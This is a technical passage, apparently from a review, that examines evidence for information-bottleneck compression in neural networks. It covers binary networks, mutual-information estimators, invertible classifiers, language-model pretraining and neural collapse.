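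Far beyond these limits, an estimate from n examples can miss compression because it cannot exceed log₂ n bits. If the information in a 20-neuron layer falls from 20 bits to 15 during training, an estimate from 10,000 examples stays near 13.3 bits and shows little of the fall.

Nothnagel and Geiger criticize two earlier studies on these grounds. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck* (2020), Raj, Nayak and Kalyani trained networks whose weights and activations could only be −1 or +1. They found no separate compression phase on the 2017 task. On MNIST, I(X;T) fell from the start of training, while the network was fitting the labels. They concluded that binary networks have too little capacity to store surplus detail first and discard it later. But the later MNIST layers had 20 neurons, far too many for the available images.

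The size of the fall that Raj and colleagues measured is therefore unreliable, though its direction is probably right. The plug-in estimate tends to be too low, so the information at the start was, if anything, higher than measured. The estimate at the end was well below the ceiling, which suggests that the images really had come to share a small number of patterns.

Nothnagel and Geiger also criticize the work of Lorenzen and colleagues. A layer of eight neurons with 8 bits each has 2⁶⁴ ≈ 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. The objection applies to the MNIST results even for the two-neuron layer, which has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. By the same rule, measuring that layer reliably would take about 17 million images, and MNIST has 70,000. The results on the 2017 task are not affected, because the count there includes every input.

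### 375 networks with binary activations

Nothnagel and Geiger designed their experiments to stay within these limits. They trained 125 configurations three times each, for 375 networks. The hidden fully connected layers had binary activations and real-valued weights. Since a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, training used a standard substitute that passes the gradient through unchanged if the neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, and sets it to zero otherwise.

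They used four datasets: the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. The networks ranged from stacks of narrow layers to LeNet-5, an early convolutional network whose convolutional layers they left unrounded. Many configurations differed only in the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training.

They measured information on validation images (about 800 for the 2017 task and 10,000 for each of the others), mostly in layers of ten neurons. Two layers in the 2017 networks, with eight and ten neurons, exceeded their own limit. Counting all 4,096 inputs, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had done, would have avoided this.

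For each layer, they computed the fall in I(X;T) from its peak to its average over the last 50 epochs, as a fraction of the peak. This compression score is much like that of Chelombiev and colleagues. Compression occurred to some degree on all four datasets, and a large majority of the experiments scored 25% or more. Stronger weight decay tended to increase the score on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10, but its effect on the other two was less clear. Where they could compare layers of the same small network, the later layer compressed less.

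One MNIST network, with an accuracy of 96.8%, came close to the ideal of the original theory. Its last hidden layer had ten neurons and could produce 1,024 patterns, but by the end of training it held only slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the input. This suggests that the layer used roughly one pattern per digit, which would make its features nearly minimal.

Other networks with positive scores behaved differently. In a small FashionMNIST network, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer fell at first, then rose until it matched the value in the previous layer. Since the last layer is a function of the previous one, equal values mean that it only relabels the previous layer's patterns and merges none of them. Nothnagel and Geiger could therefore tell from the information plane that the layer had become redundant. Its compression score was still positive because I(X;T) ended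 below its peak.

In a LeNet-5 network trained on CIFAR-10, the two phases came in the reverse of the predicted order. I(X;T) dropped early in training, faster than I(T;Y) rose. The network reached only 53.3% accuracy, and Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the difficulty of the task may explain the order, and that I(T;Y) may have started to rise only after I(X;T) stopped falling.

In all the examples shown in detail, I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch. In ordinary networks, the binned estimate of I(X;T) usually rises first, and the difference probably comes from how the networks start. Small random weights give an ordinary network activations near zero, which all fall into a few bins. A binary neuron responds only to the sign of its input, so small random weights already produce a wide variety of activation patterns. The early rise on many information planes may therefore partly reflect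 the growth of small activations rather than a gain in information about the input.

A layer can have a positive compression score without a separate late phase of compression. If ten binary neurons start with nearly random patterns that carry 9 bits of information, and training steadily organizes them into patterns that carry 6, the score is 33%, even if fitting and compression happened together throughout training. These experiments therefore support the claim that trained layers often hold less information than they did earlier in training, but not the 2017 claim that training has two phases in a fixed order.

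### Retained information and accuracy

If compression helped networks generalize, those that retained less information should have been more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this with rank correlations between I(X;T) and validation accuracy, both averaged over the last 50 epochs, among networks of the same design. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about the input did better. Some of the results for the last hidden layer are:

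| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raj and colleagues' design with a ten-neuron layer added | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Hourglass (narrow in the middle) | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck (narrow near the end) | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 with other layer widths | 0.49 |
| 2017 task | Narrowing layers | 0.55 |

These include the lowest and the highest of all 19 correlations. Twelve of the 19 were positive, all statistically significant at the 5% level, and seven were negative, four of them significantly. The sign changed even among networks trained on the same dataset, so there is no general rule that less information means better performance.

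Nothnagel and Geiger's explanation is that a representation can shrink either by dropping detail that is irrelevant to the label or by losing information about the label itself, as happens in a network that fails to learn its task. In the example of the sixteen photographs, a network that starts from half-classes has 3 bits about the input. It can reach 2 bits by dropping either the lighting or the distinctions between cats and dogs and between cars and trucks. The compression score is 33% in both cases, but only dropping the lighting keeps all the label information.

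Some of the positive correlations seem to have this cause. The hourglass and bottleneck groups, which produced the two highest correlations, include networks with a layer of only two binary neurons. Such a layer can produce only four patterns, so it cannot separate ten classes, and later layers cannot restore the lost information. These networks necessarily have both low information and low accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether discarding irrelevant detail is useful.

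Weight decay complicates the results for the other groups because it changes both I(X;T) and accuracy. In a small version of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, stronger decay steadily reduced I(X;T), while accuracy first improved and then declined. Moderate decay presumably reduced overfitting, and strong decay then prevented the network from learning enough. The correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy is therefore negative at weaker decay strengths and positive at stronger ones. The overall correlation of −0.26, which is not significant, depends mainly on which decay strengths the experimenters chose.

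The explanation does not cover the MNIST networks with the correlation of −0.76, where stronger weight decay lowered accuracy but raised I(X;T). Nothnagel and Geiger call this surprising and leave it to future work. A correlation across decay strengths also cannot show whether compression causes good performance. A better test would hold label information and regularization fixed and vary only the within-class surplus.

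### Small layers and wide layers

These experiments show that when information about the input is finite, it does fall during ordinary training in some networks with small layers, so the 2017 result was not merely an artifact of binning. This compression does not happen in every network, and a network can perform well without it. Whether surplus information harms generalization remains open even at this scale, because every comparison also changed the regularization, the architecture or the amount of label information.

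None of the methods extends easily to wide layers. Counting reaches its ceiling, and better estimators help only a little. Wu and Yang prove that with fewer than about k/log k samples, where k is the number of possible patterns, no method can estimate the entropy reliably for every distribution. For 128 binary neurons, that is more than 10³⁶ samples. A layer that uses only a few of its patterns would need far fewer, but as Nothnagel and Geiger point out, researchers don't know in advance whether a layer does this. Making the network narrower or coarser keeps the count manageable but can also worsen its performance, as it did for Lorenzen and colleagues.

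Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, tried to get around the limit by estimating mutual information from short codes instead of the original high-dimensional data. They used the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues and produced the codes with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a much shorter code. Estimating from short codes requires far fewer samples, and the mutual information is unchanged if the original data can be recovered exactly from the code. In a convolutional MNIST classifier, they found several fitting and compression phases rather than one of each, and these appeared to follow changes in how fast the loss was falling.

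The method assumes that images and features vary in only a few independent ways. If the code loses something, the error in the measured information can be of any size, because an autoencoder keeps what helps it reproduce the values it compresses, and that may not be what carries the information. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one whose activations vary widely but are unrelated to the input, and one whose activations vary slightly but identify the input exactly. The best linear code of length one keeps the first neuron and drops the second, so the measured information is zero.

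## Measurements in large networks for images and language

The layers of practical networks are far too wide for the methods used to make information finite and measurable in small networks. Researchers have therefore measured other quantities, such as how similar the features of different images are or how well a decoder can reconstruct the input from the features.

### Convolutional networks on the information plane

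Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained tanh networks of various widths and depths on MNIST and FashionMNIST and, using bins 0.67 wide, found no compression phase. In every convolutional layer, I(X;T) stayed at log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, the maximum for the 10,000 images they measured. One network also had hidden fully connected layers, and these did not compress either. Only the output layer's information changed during training, and it increased.

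Because tanh saturates on both sides, Li and Liu took this as evidence that compression is not a universal mechanism. But binning cannot detect compression in layers this wide (the hidden fully connected layers had 500 to 1,024 neurons), so the result is weak evidence for or against their conclusion.

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, avoided bins by comparing images in pairs. If two images have features a and b in some layer, their similarity is

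k(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ²)

This is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for features much further apart than the width σ. For a batch of N images, the similarities form an N × N matrix. Dividing it by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and its entropy is

S = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

For two images with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit when s = 0, 0.81 bits when s = 0.5, and zero when s = 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues used batches of 100 images, for which the entropy can reach log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the images form ten equal groups, with identical features inside each group and no similarity between groups, the entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

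The counterpart of I(X;T) is this entropy for the images plus the same entropy for the features, minus a joint entropy. The joint entropy is computed by multiplying the similarity of each pair of images by the similarity of their features. On normally distributed data with 100 dimensions, the results had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true mutual information, though on a different scale.

An earlier version of the method computed a separate similarity for each channel (the output of one filter) and multiplied them. This fails in wide layers. Two images with a similarity of 0.9 in each of 512 channels get an overall similarity of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, as if they had nothing in common. *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* (Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou, 2020) reports that the earlier version's estimates for VGG16, a standard 16-layer image classifier,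 violated the data processing inequality. Wickstrøm and colleagues use one similarity for the whole layer, and their average estimates satisfied the inequality for all but one pair of neighboring layers in VGG16.

In one experiment, VGG16 was trained on CIFAR-10 and the results were averaged over two runs. On the training images, several layers showed a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. On the test images, the fitting phase was also clear, but only the output layer showed compression. The network correctly classified nearly all the training images and about 90% of the test images.

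The compression hardly extended to new images, which is a problem for the claim that compression explains generalization. In a smaller fully connected network trained on MNIST, a common rule for preventing overfitting would have stopped training before several layers compressed. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting. They also point out that very large networks sometimes improve again when trained for much longer.

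Their measure depends on the width σ, which they choose for each layer so that the similarities match the labels as closely as possible, with high values within classes and low values between them. The chosen width scales with the features, so uniform shrinking does not count as compression. But this choice also makes the measurement depend on the labels. Once the classes form separate clusters, the best width makes images of the same class look almost identical, and the entropy of the features approaches 3.3 bits however much detail remains inside the clusters. A fall in this measure is therefore good evidence that classes are clustering, but weak evidence that the features have lost detail about the image.

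### A classifier with an exact inverse

In an invertible network there is nothing to estimate, because one can calculate the input from the features. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each block of the network splits its activations into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b

b′ = a + F(b)

F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. Setting b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(a′) undoes the block.

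The inputs can be recovered even if F destroys information. Suppose F(b) = max(0, b − 4), which turns every number up to 4 into zero. The pair (a, b) = (3, 5) becomes (5, 4), since F(5) = 1. The first output gives b = 5, and subtracting F(5) from the second gives a = 4 − 1 = 3. Many classifiers also discard values when they reduce an image's resolution. i-RevNet instead moves neighboring values into separate channels, which lowers the resolution without losing any values.

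Only after the last block does the network lose information. It then averages each channel over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues compared two versions with an ordinary ResNet and with RevNet, a partly reversible predecessor:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet, 56 layers | 28 million | 25.2% |
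| i-RevNet with enlarged layers | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet with layers the size of the input | 29 million | 26.7% |

They reconstructed ImageNet images from the features of the last version with a relative error of about three millionths, close to the computer's rounding error. The features also distinguished between classes. On a subset of 100 classes, both a linear classifier and one that copies the label of the nearest training example were more accurate on features from deeper layers, much as they were with ResNet's features. The classifiers were nearly as accurate when they used only the 200 or so directions in which the final features vary most.

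i-RevNet therefore refutes the claim that a network must discard information in its hidden layers to classify complicated images well. Its features are complete for the input and discriminative at once. It does not show that ordinary networks keep everything, or that discarding information has no benefits. Matching ResNet took about seven times as many parameters, and at a similar size i-RevNet made 2 percentage points more errors, though Jacobsen and colleagues expect that further tuning would narrow the gap.

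A weaker form of the compression claim can also hold in an invertible network. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the features respond to small changes in a typical image, which can vary in about 150,000 independent directions. The 1,000 directions with the strongest responses accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and the top 10,000 for 97%. The exact inverse can recover changes in the remaining directions, but a little noise in the features would hide them. An estimator that adds noise could therefore show compression even when the network has lost no information. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the network's success to progressive contraction and separation of the classes, which is geometric compression.

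### Reconstructing images during training

Most networks have no exact inverse, but researchers can train a decoder to approximate one. Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, did this for an 11-layer VGG, a 10-layer ResNet and a single-layer classifier, using MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At several points during each network's training, they trained a new decoder for 30 epochs to reconstruct the images from a layer's activations and recorded its squared error.

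The decoder's error stayed nearly constant for the first few iterations, then fell, and later rose again, while the classifier's accuracy kept improving. This pattern was clearest in layers near the output and not noticeable in layers near the input. In the late layers, the information about the image that this decoder could use therefore increased and then decreased, much as the 2017 theory predicts for I(X;T).

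Schneider and Prabhushankar explain the late rise with a model of a single-layer classifier. In their model, each class has strong examples, with pronounced features, and weak ones. Consider a version with two classes in which an example of strength v gets the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wv)) for its correct class, and w grows during training:

| w | Weak example (v = 1) | Strong example (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
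| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

At w = 0, the output carries no information about the example. At w = 1, it carries information about both the example's class and its strength. At w = 5, both probabilities are close to 1, so a linear decoder can recover the class but hardly the strength. For a model with many classes, Schneider and Prabhushankar prove that the reconstruction error falls and then rises. It rises because the output probabilities saturate, much as a tanh neuron does. Their proof uses the gradient of the whole training set, so this kind of compression does not need gradient noise.

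The lost detail can matter for other tasks. Schneider and Prabhushankar froze networks at different points in training and trained a linear classifier on their features for a new task, such as classifying CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100, or naming an image's dominant color. Accuracy on the new task tended to peak around when reconstruction was best, well before accuracy on the original task peaked.

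### How much of its own input a layer preserves

A reconstruction of the whole image from a layer's output reflects the combined effects of that layer and every layer before it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these effects by testing how much of each layer's input can be recovered from its output. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet.

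A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input. A patch of 3 × 3 positions with 128 channels contains 1,152 numbers, which the layer may turn into 128. Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images and calculated the linear decoder that best reconstructs the patches from the layer's output. They then scored the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images:

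R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always answering with the average patch.

In layers with filters larger than 1 × 1, R² generally fell with depth. In seven of the nine networks, it fell from about 1.0 in the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. In MobileNetV2, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last such layer to 0.79 in the last.

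Much of this loss comes from the architecture. A layer that turns 1,152 numbers into 128 must lose something unless the patches vary in only a few directions. Layers with 1 × 1 filters that increase the number of channels had an R² near 1 at every depth. The most consistent predictor was what Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression, which is the number of directions that contain 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of output channels. For example, four layers of ResNet50 all turn 1,152 numbers into 128, but their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the layer with the least varied input had the highest R².

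To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's weights with random ones and kept its input patches the same. They did this for 13 models: the nine ImageNet networks, and VGG16 and ResNet18 each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaged over a model's layers, the trained weights changed R² relative to the random ones by between −0.103 (AlexNet) and +0.039 (ResNet18 on CIFAR-10). Trained weights lowered R² in 10 of the 13 models, but in three of those the drop was less than 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues regard as too small for their decoder to measure reliably. These effects are small compared with the fall of 0.6 or more over depth.

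Larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the averages. In SqueezeNet, training raised R² by 0.167 in layers that use 1 × 1 filters to reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in layers with larger filters, for a net change of −0.006. Spiridonov and colleagues also copied single properties of the trained weights onto random weights. Copying the directions to which the filters respond raised R² in 11 of 13 models. Copying how unevenly the response is spread over those directions lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each neuron is active. Training thus seems to point the filters at the parts of the input that vary most, while making the layer more selective.

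These scores describe one layer's input, not the whole image. The last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 when trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the layers, random weights produced the same gap between the two datasets, so the gap comes from the inputs the layers receive. The features for ten classes probably already vary in fewer directions than those for a hundred. A high score can therefore mean that earlier layers have already removed the detail. At the extreme, a layer whose input contains only the class can pass it on and score 1, although almost nothing of the image is left.

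A network can also score low and still keep the detail. A 3 × 3 layer uses most input positions in nine different patches, but the decoder receives the output for only one of them. If such a layer has 128 input and 128 output channels and keeps the resolution, it produces as many numbers as it receives, even though it counts as a ninefold reduction in the test. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry the input around the layer. Where the layer is a bottleneck, larger nonlinear decoders recovered more than the linear one.

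R² and mutual information can give opposite answers about whether training makes a layer keep more or less of its input. Spiridonov and colleagues modeled the patches of four ResNet18 layers as normally distributed with a little added noise, which makes mutual information easy to calculate. In the three layers after the first, trained filters held less information about their input than random ones (206 bits against 261 in one case). Yet in two of those three layers, the trained filters had the higher R² when the noise was low. R² mostly reflects the directions in which the patches vary a lot, while mutual information also counts directions in which they vary little.

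### Input and target in a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so its training data has no separate labels. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) take X to be the text up to and including the current token, and Y to be the text after it. Y includes more than the next token because, during training, errors in predicting later tokens also adjust the model's features for the current one.

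Long contexts almost never occur twice, so their probabilities can't be estimated. Conklin and colleagues therefore shorten X and Y to the same length, between one and four tokens. At the word "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat", X is "sat" and Y is "on" if the length is one, or "cat sat" and "on the" if it is two. T is the model's list of activations for the current token, which the model computes from all the preceding text, whatever the length of X and Y.

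Conklin and colleagues estimate mutual information with a soft version of binning. They pick 100 random directions and spread each activation vector's weight across them, with more weight on the directions closest to the vector's own. Averaging the weights over all vectors gives a distribution, whose entropy serves as H(T). Averaging over vectors that share the same X gives H(T|X) in the same way. Suppose there are two directions and two equally common tokens. If the vectors for one token have 90% of their weight on the first direction and those for the other have 10%, H(T) is 1 bit, H(T|X) is 0.47 bits and I(X;T) is 0.53 bits. The researchers average the results over all layers and divide by the maximum, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, to get a scale from 0 to 1.

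Because the estimator uses only directions, it does not count uniform shrinking as compression. But it is very coarse. Among the finished models tested, the highest I(X;T) for single tokens was 0.15 on this scale, or about 1 bit, and I(T;Y) was lower. A good language model's predictions contain several bits about the next token, so the estimator must miss most of the information the features hold. Conklin and colleagues claim only to compare models and checkpoints on the same text, not to measure the true entropy.

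### Compression during pretraining

Conklin and colleagues mainly used OLMo2, a family of models whose developers, unlike most, publish checkpoints from throughout training. They measured the models on 10,000 samples of web text. In the model with 7 billion parameters, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) first rose together. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of the remaining training, starting around the time the loss began to level off. The pattern also appeared with two other collections of text and with 50 directions instead of 100.

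With single tokens, I(T;Y) held steady while I(T;X) fell, as the 2017 theory predicts. With three or four tokens, both fell, so those results do not show a compression phase in the original sense. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the text before and after a given point is so similar that a model can hardly compress one without also compressing the other.

The pattern also varied between models. The OLMo2 model with 32 billion parameters behaved like the 7-billion model, but the 1-billion model did not compress much after its first phase. Conklin and colleagues propose that it was too small for its data. In Pythia, an older family, the 1.4-billion model compressed while the 6.9-billion model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set of about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model.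 Either explanation may be right, but together they could account for almost any outcome. Testing them would require varying model size and the amount of training data independently.

### What "optimal" means in these results

Conklin and colleagues report that pretraining approaches optimal compression. They measure this by the ratio I(T;Y) / I(X;T), which is 1 on the line where the two quantities are equal. If the input leaves the target uncertain, the optimal curve of the information bottleneck lies below this line. For example, if X is one random bit and Y equals X 90% of the time, keeping X exactly gives a ratio of 0.53, and no representation can exceed 0.64. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the line is a looser limit than the curve, which they could compute only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

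Shortening the context also means that the line may no longer be a limit. It is a limit only if T depends on Y solely through X, but T also reflects earlier text that the shortened X leaves out. Suppose the next token always repeats the one before the current token, the current token is unrelated to both, and T stores only the earlier one. T then contains no information about the current token but fully determines the next, so the ratio is infinite. A model's ratio can therefore rise because the model makes better use of earlier context, even if it discards nothing.

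Features can also have a high ratio without containing all the information about the label. The animal-or-vehicle map has a ratio of 1, the same as the class map, although it contains only half of that information.

Conklin and colleagues compared their measures with the average scores of 47 models on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions:

| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
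|---|---|
| I(X;T), single tokens | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y), single tokens | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The last measure is the information that the features hold about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response.

The ratio predicts performance even though it is calculated on web text unrelated to the benchmarks. But models with better scores also tend to differ in size, data and training methods, so the correlation does not show that compression made them better. In the better models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens just before it, which suggests that these models keep different information about the input, but not necessarily less. The ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions (a correlation of 0.07), but information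 about preferences did (0.39).

### Entropy from layer to layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of trained language models using the same kind of eigenvalue entropy as Wickstrøm and colleagues, but they applied it to the tokens within a single prompt and measured similarity by the dot product of the tokens' activation vectors. In models that predict text from left to right, the entropy fell toward the middle layers and then rose again, a pattern they call a compression valley. The valley was much weaker in models that read text in both directions, but it also appeared in image models that predict an image piece by piece, so they attribute it to the training objective rather than to language.

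Skean and colleagues also tested each layer's features on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% across models, and the best layer was often near the middle. They argue that these layers balance keeping useful information with discarding noise.

The entropy, however, describes how evenly the activation vectors spread over different directions. Four tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length have an entropy of 2 bits. If one vector becomes 30 times longer, the entropy drops to about 0.04 bits, although the four tokens are as easy to tell apart as before. The valley cannot be a temporary loss of information about the prompt, because later layers cannot recover lost information, by the data processing inequality.

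The link between the valley and good features is also uncertain. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same valley at 40% to 60% of the models' depth, but the features separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after the entropy had started to rise. Low entropy alone therefore does not identify the best layer. Skean and colleagues suggest another reason the last layer often does worse, that it becomes too specialized in the prediction task the model was trained on.

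## Tests that measure class clustering or usable information instead

Because mutual information is hard to measure in wide layers, some researchers have kept the idea that good features drop irrelevant detail but replaced I(X;T) with another quantity. These replacements are often easier to measure, but results about them do not necessarily apply to the original claims.

### Neural collapse

Training often continues long after a classifier labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall as the network assigns higher probability to the correct classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports four changes in the features of the last hidden layer during this period, together called neural collapse.

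1. The features of each class shrink toward the class's mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and spread as far apart as possible.
3. The final linear classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, has a cosine of −1/(C−1). The means of the four classes of photographs would form a regular tetrahedron, and the cosine of each angle would be −1/3.

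Complete collapse would map all training examples of a class to a single point, far from the points for other classes, so the features would be sufficient, minimal and discriminative on the training set.

Neural collapse is geometric compression, so a nearly collapsed layer can still retain all the information about its input. If four cat photographs have the features 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003, they form a tight cluster, but each value still identifies its photograph.

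Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. The scatter within classes, relative to the distances between class means, kept falling after the training error had reached zero. Over the same period, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for two of the three ImageNet networks and for one CIFAR-100 network. For each combination, Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy in the last epoch, which favors runs that improve late.

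*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. It also reports that, in several other settings, networks whose features collapsed more on the training set performed worse on new data.

### From clustering to information

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect clustering to the within-class surplus I(X;T|Y). They divide the last hidden layer's features by the length of the longest feature vector, so that no vector is longer than 1, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each feature. Let s² be the average squared distance between an input's rescaled features and the mean for its class, before the noise. Then, in bits,

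I(X;T|Y) ≤ s² / (2σ² ln 2)

The proof uses the fact that a normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. This limits the surplus for a single feature to ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²). Replacing the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it gives the simpler bound.

With s² = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the surplus is at most 0.72 bits. If s² falls to 0.0025, the limit falls to 0.18 bits. With s² = 0.01 and a noise of only σ = 0.01, the limit is 72 bits, which is too loose to be useful. Tight clusters therefore guarantee a small surplus only if they are tight compared with the assumed noise. A small surplus does not guarantee tight clusters, as Adilova and colleagues showed with scattered, low-information networks.

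A second bound concerns errors on new data. Let m be the distance, in rescaled units, from a class's mean to the boundary with another class, and suppose that the mean is on the correct side. The probability that an input of the first class lands on the wrong side is at most

s² / (s² + m²)

With ten classes, the bound is the sum of nine such terms. If m = 0.3 for every pair, s² = 0.01 gives a useless upper limit of 90% on the error rate, while s² = 0.001 gives about 10%. The bound depends on scatter and on the distance to the boundary, not on mutual information, so it does not show that a small I(X;T) improves generalization.

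Both bounds use the scatter over all possible inputs, whereas neural collapse describes the scatter over the training set. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the difference between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class. But the constants in the proof are large, and for the roughly 100 images per class in their main experiment, the theorem allows a difference well above 1. Because s² can never exceed 1, the theorem doesn't show whether new images cluster too, and this has to be tested experimentally.

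### Why clustering can come late

Their last theorem concerns timing. It covers gradient descent on the whole training set, with squared error as the loss and a weight decay of strength λ. With step size η, the training loss falls below a small value ε₁ after a number of steps of the order of

(1/η) log(1/ε₁)

The scatter on the training set becomes small, of the order of ε₁ + ε₂, after a number of steps of the order of

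(1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂)

Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the second time ten times longer and leaves the first unchanged, because weight decay gradually balances the weights of the last two layers. Once they are balanced, outputs that closely match the labels force the features before them to cluster by class as well.

This could explain late compression and also grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy peaks. In this account, the network first fits the training set with scattered features, and its accuracy on new data improves only when the features within each class cluster more tightly. However, the theorem only gives times by which fitting and clustering will have happened. It does not rule out earlier clustering, so it does not prove that there is a delay.

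The assumptions are also demanding. The first hidden layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and the later layers must not get wider from one to the next. The initial weights must meet a further condition, and the last hidden layer must be linear. The activation function must be smooth, with a slope that never falls below a positive minimum, which excludes tanh and ReLU.

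The theorem supports the 2017 account's claim that a network can fit first and compress later, but contradicts its claim that diffusion causes the compression. Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so diffusion cannot be the cause. The theorem also does not explain the original experiment, which used tanh and a loss without weight decay. Sakamoto and Sato leave open whether their mechanism also works without weight decay.

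The argument also applies only to the last hidden layer, because the proof that scatter falls does not extend to earlier ones. The bound on the surplus would hold for any layer with the same kind of noise. But the earlier layers could keep all the detail in the image until the last one discards it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, by contrast, claimed that several layers compress.

### Experiments on clustering and grokking

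The main experiments used 1,000 MNIST images and a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons each. This network does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Sakamoto and Sato made its initial weights eight times larger than usual, a known way to produce grokking, and averaged the results over five runs. Scatter on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted the training images. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Results on FashionMNIST were similar.

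Sakamoto and Sato's estimates of the within-class surplus also fell, though slightly later than the scatter when weight decay was strong. They computed the estimates by reducing the features to the four directions in which they vary most, then applying a method based on distances between neighboring points. Some estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be.

The reduction to four directions could itself make the estimated surplus fall. Once ten classes have collapsed to ten well-separated means, the directions of greatest variation mostly distinguish classes, so the estimate misses within-class detail in the other directions. A kernel-based measure of dependence, which does not need this reduction, showed the same trend. The surplus also fell in a ResNet18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 with ordinary initial weights, and it followed the scatter later in training.

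Other architectures did not show the delay. In a convolutional network, the classes clustered and test accuracy rose while the network was fitting the training images. In a small transformer trained on MNIST, scatter did not track test accuracy. Scatter is also low when all the features lie close to one point, so low scatter helps only if the class means are far apart. Scatter divided by the spread of the class means did fall as the transformer's accuracy improved.

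This distinction also matters for a disagreement about grokking. According to Sakamoto and Sato, a 2025 paper by Han and colleagues found that neural collapse appeared before generalization and so could not fully explain it. Sakamoto and Sato reply that the paper's measure of collapse includes the separation of the class means, which improves as soon as the network fits the training set. The reply is reasonable, but the transformer results show that scatter alone does not reliably indicate generalization either.

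### Detail that a classifier can use

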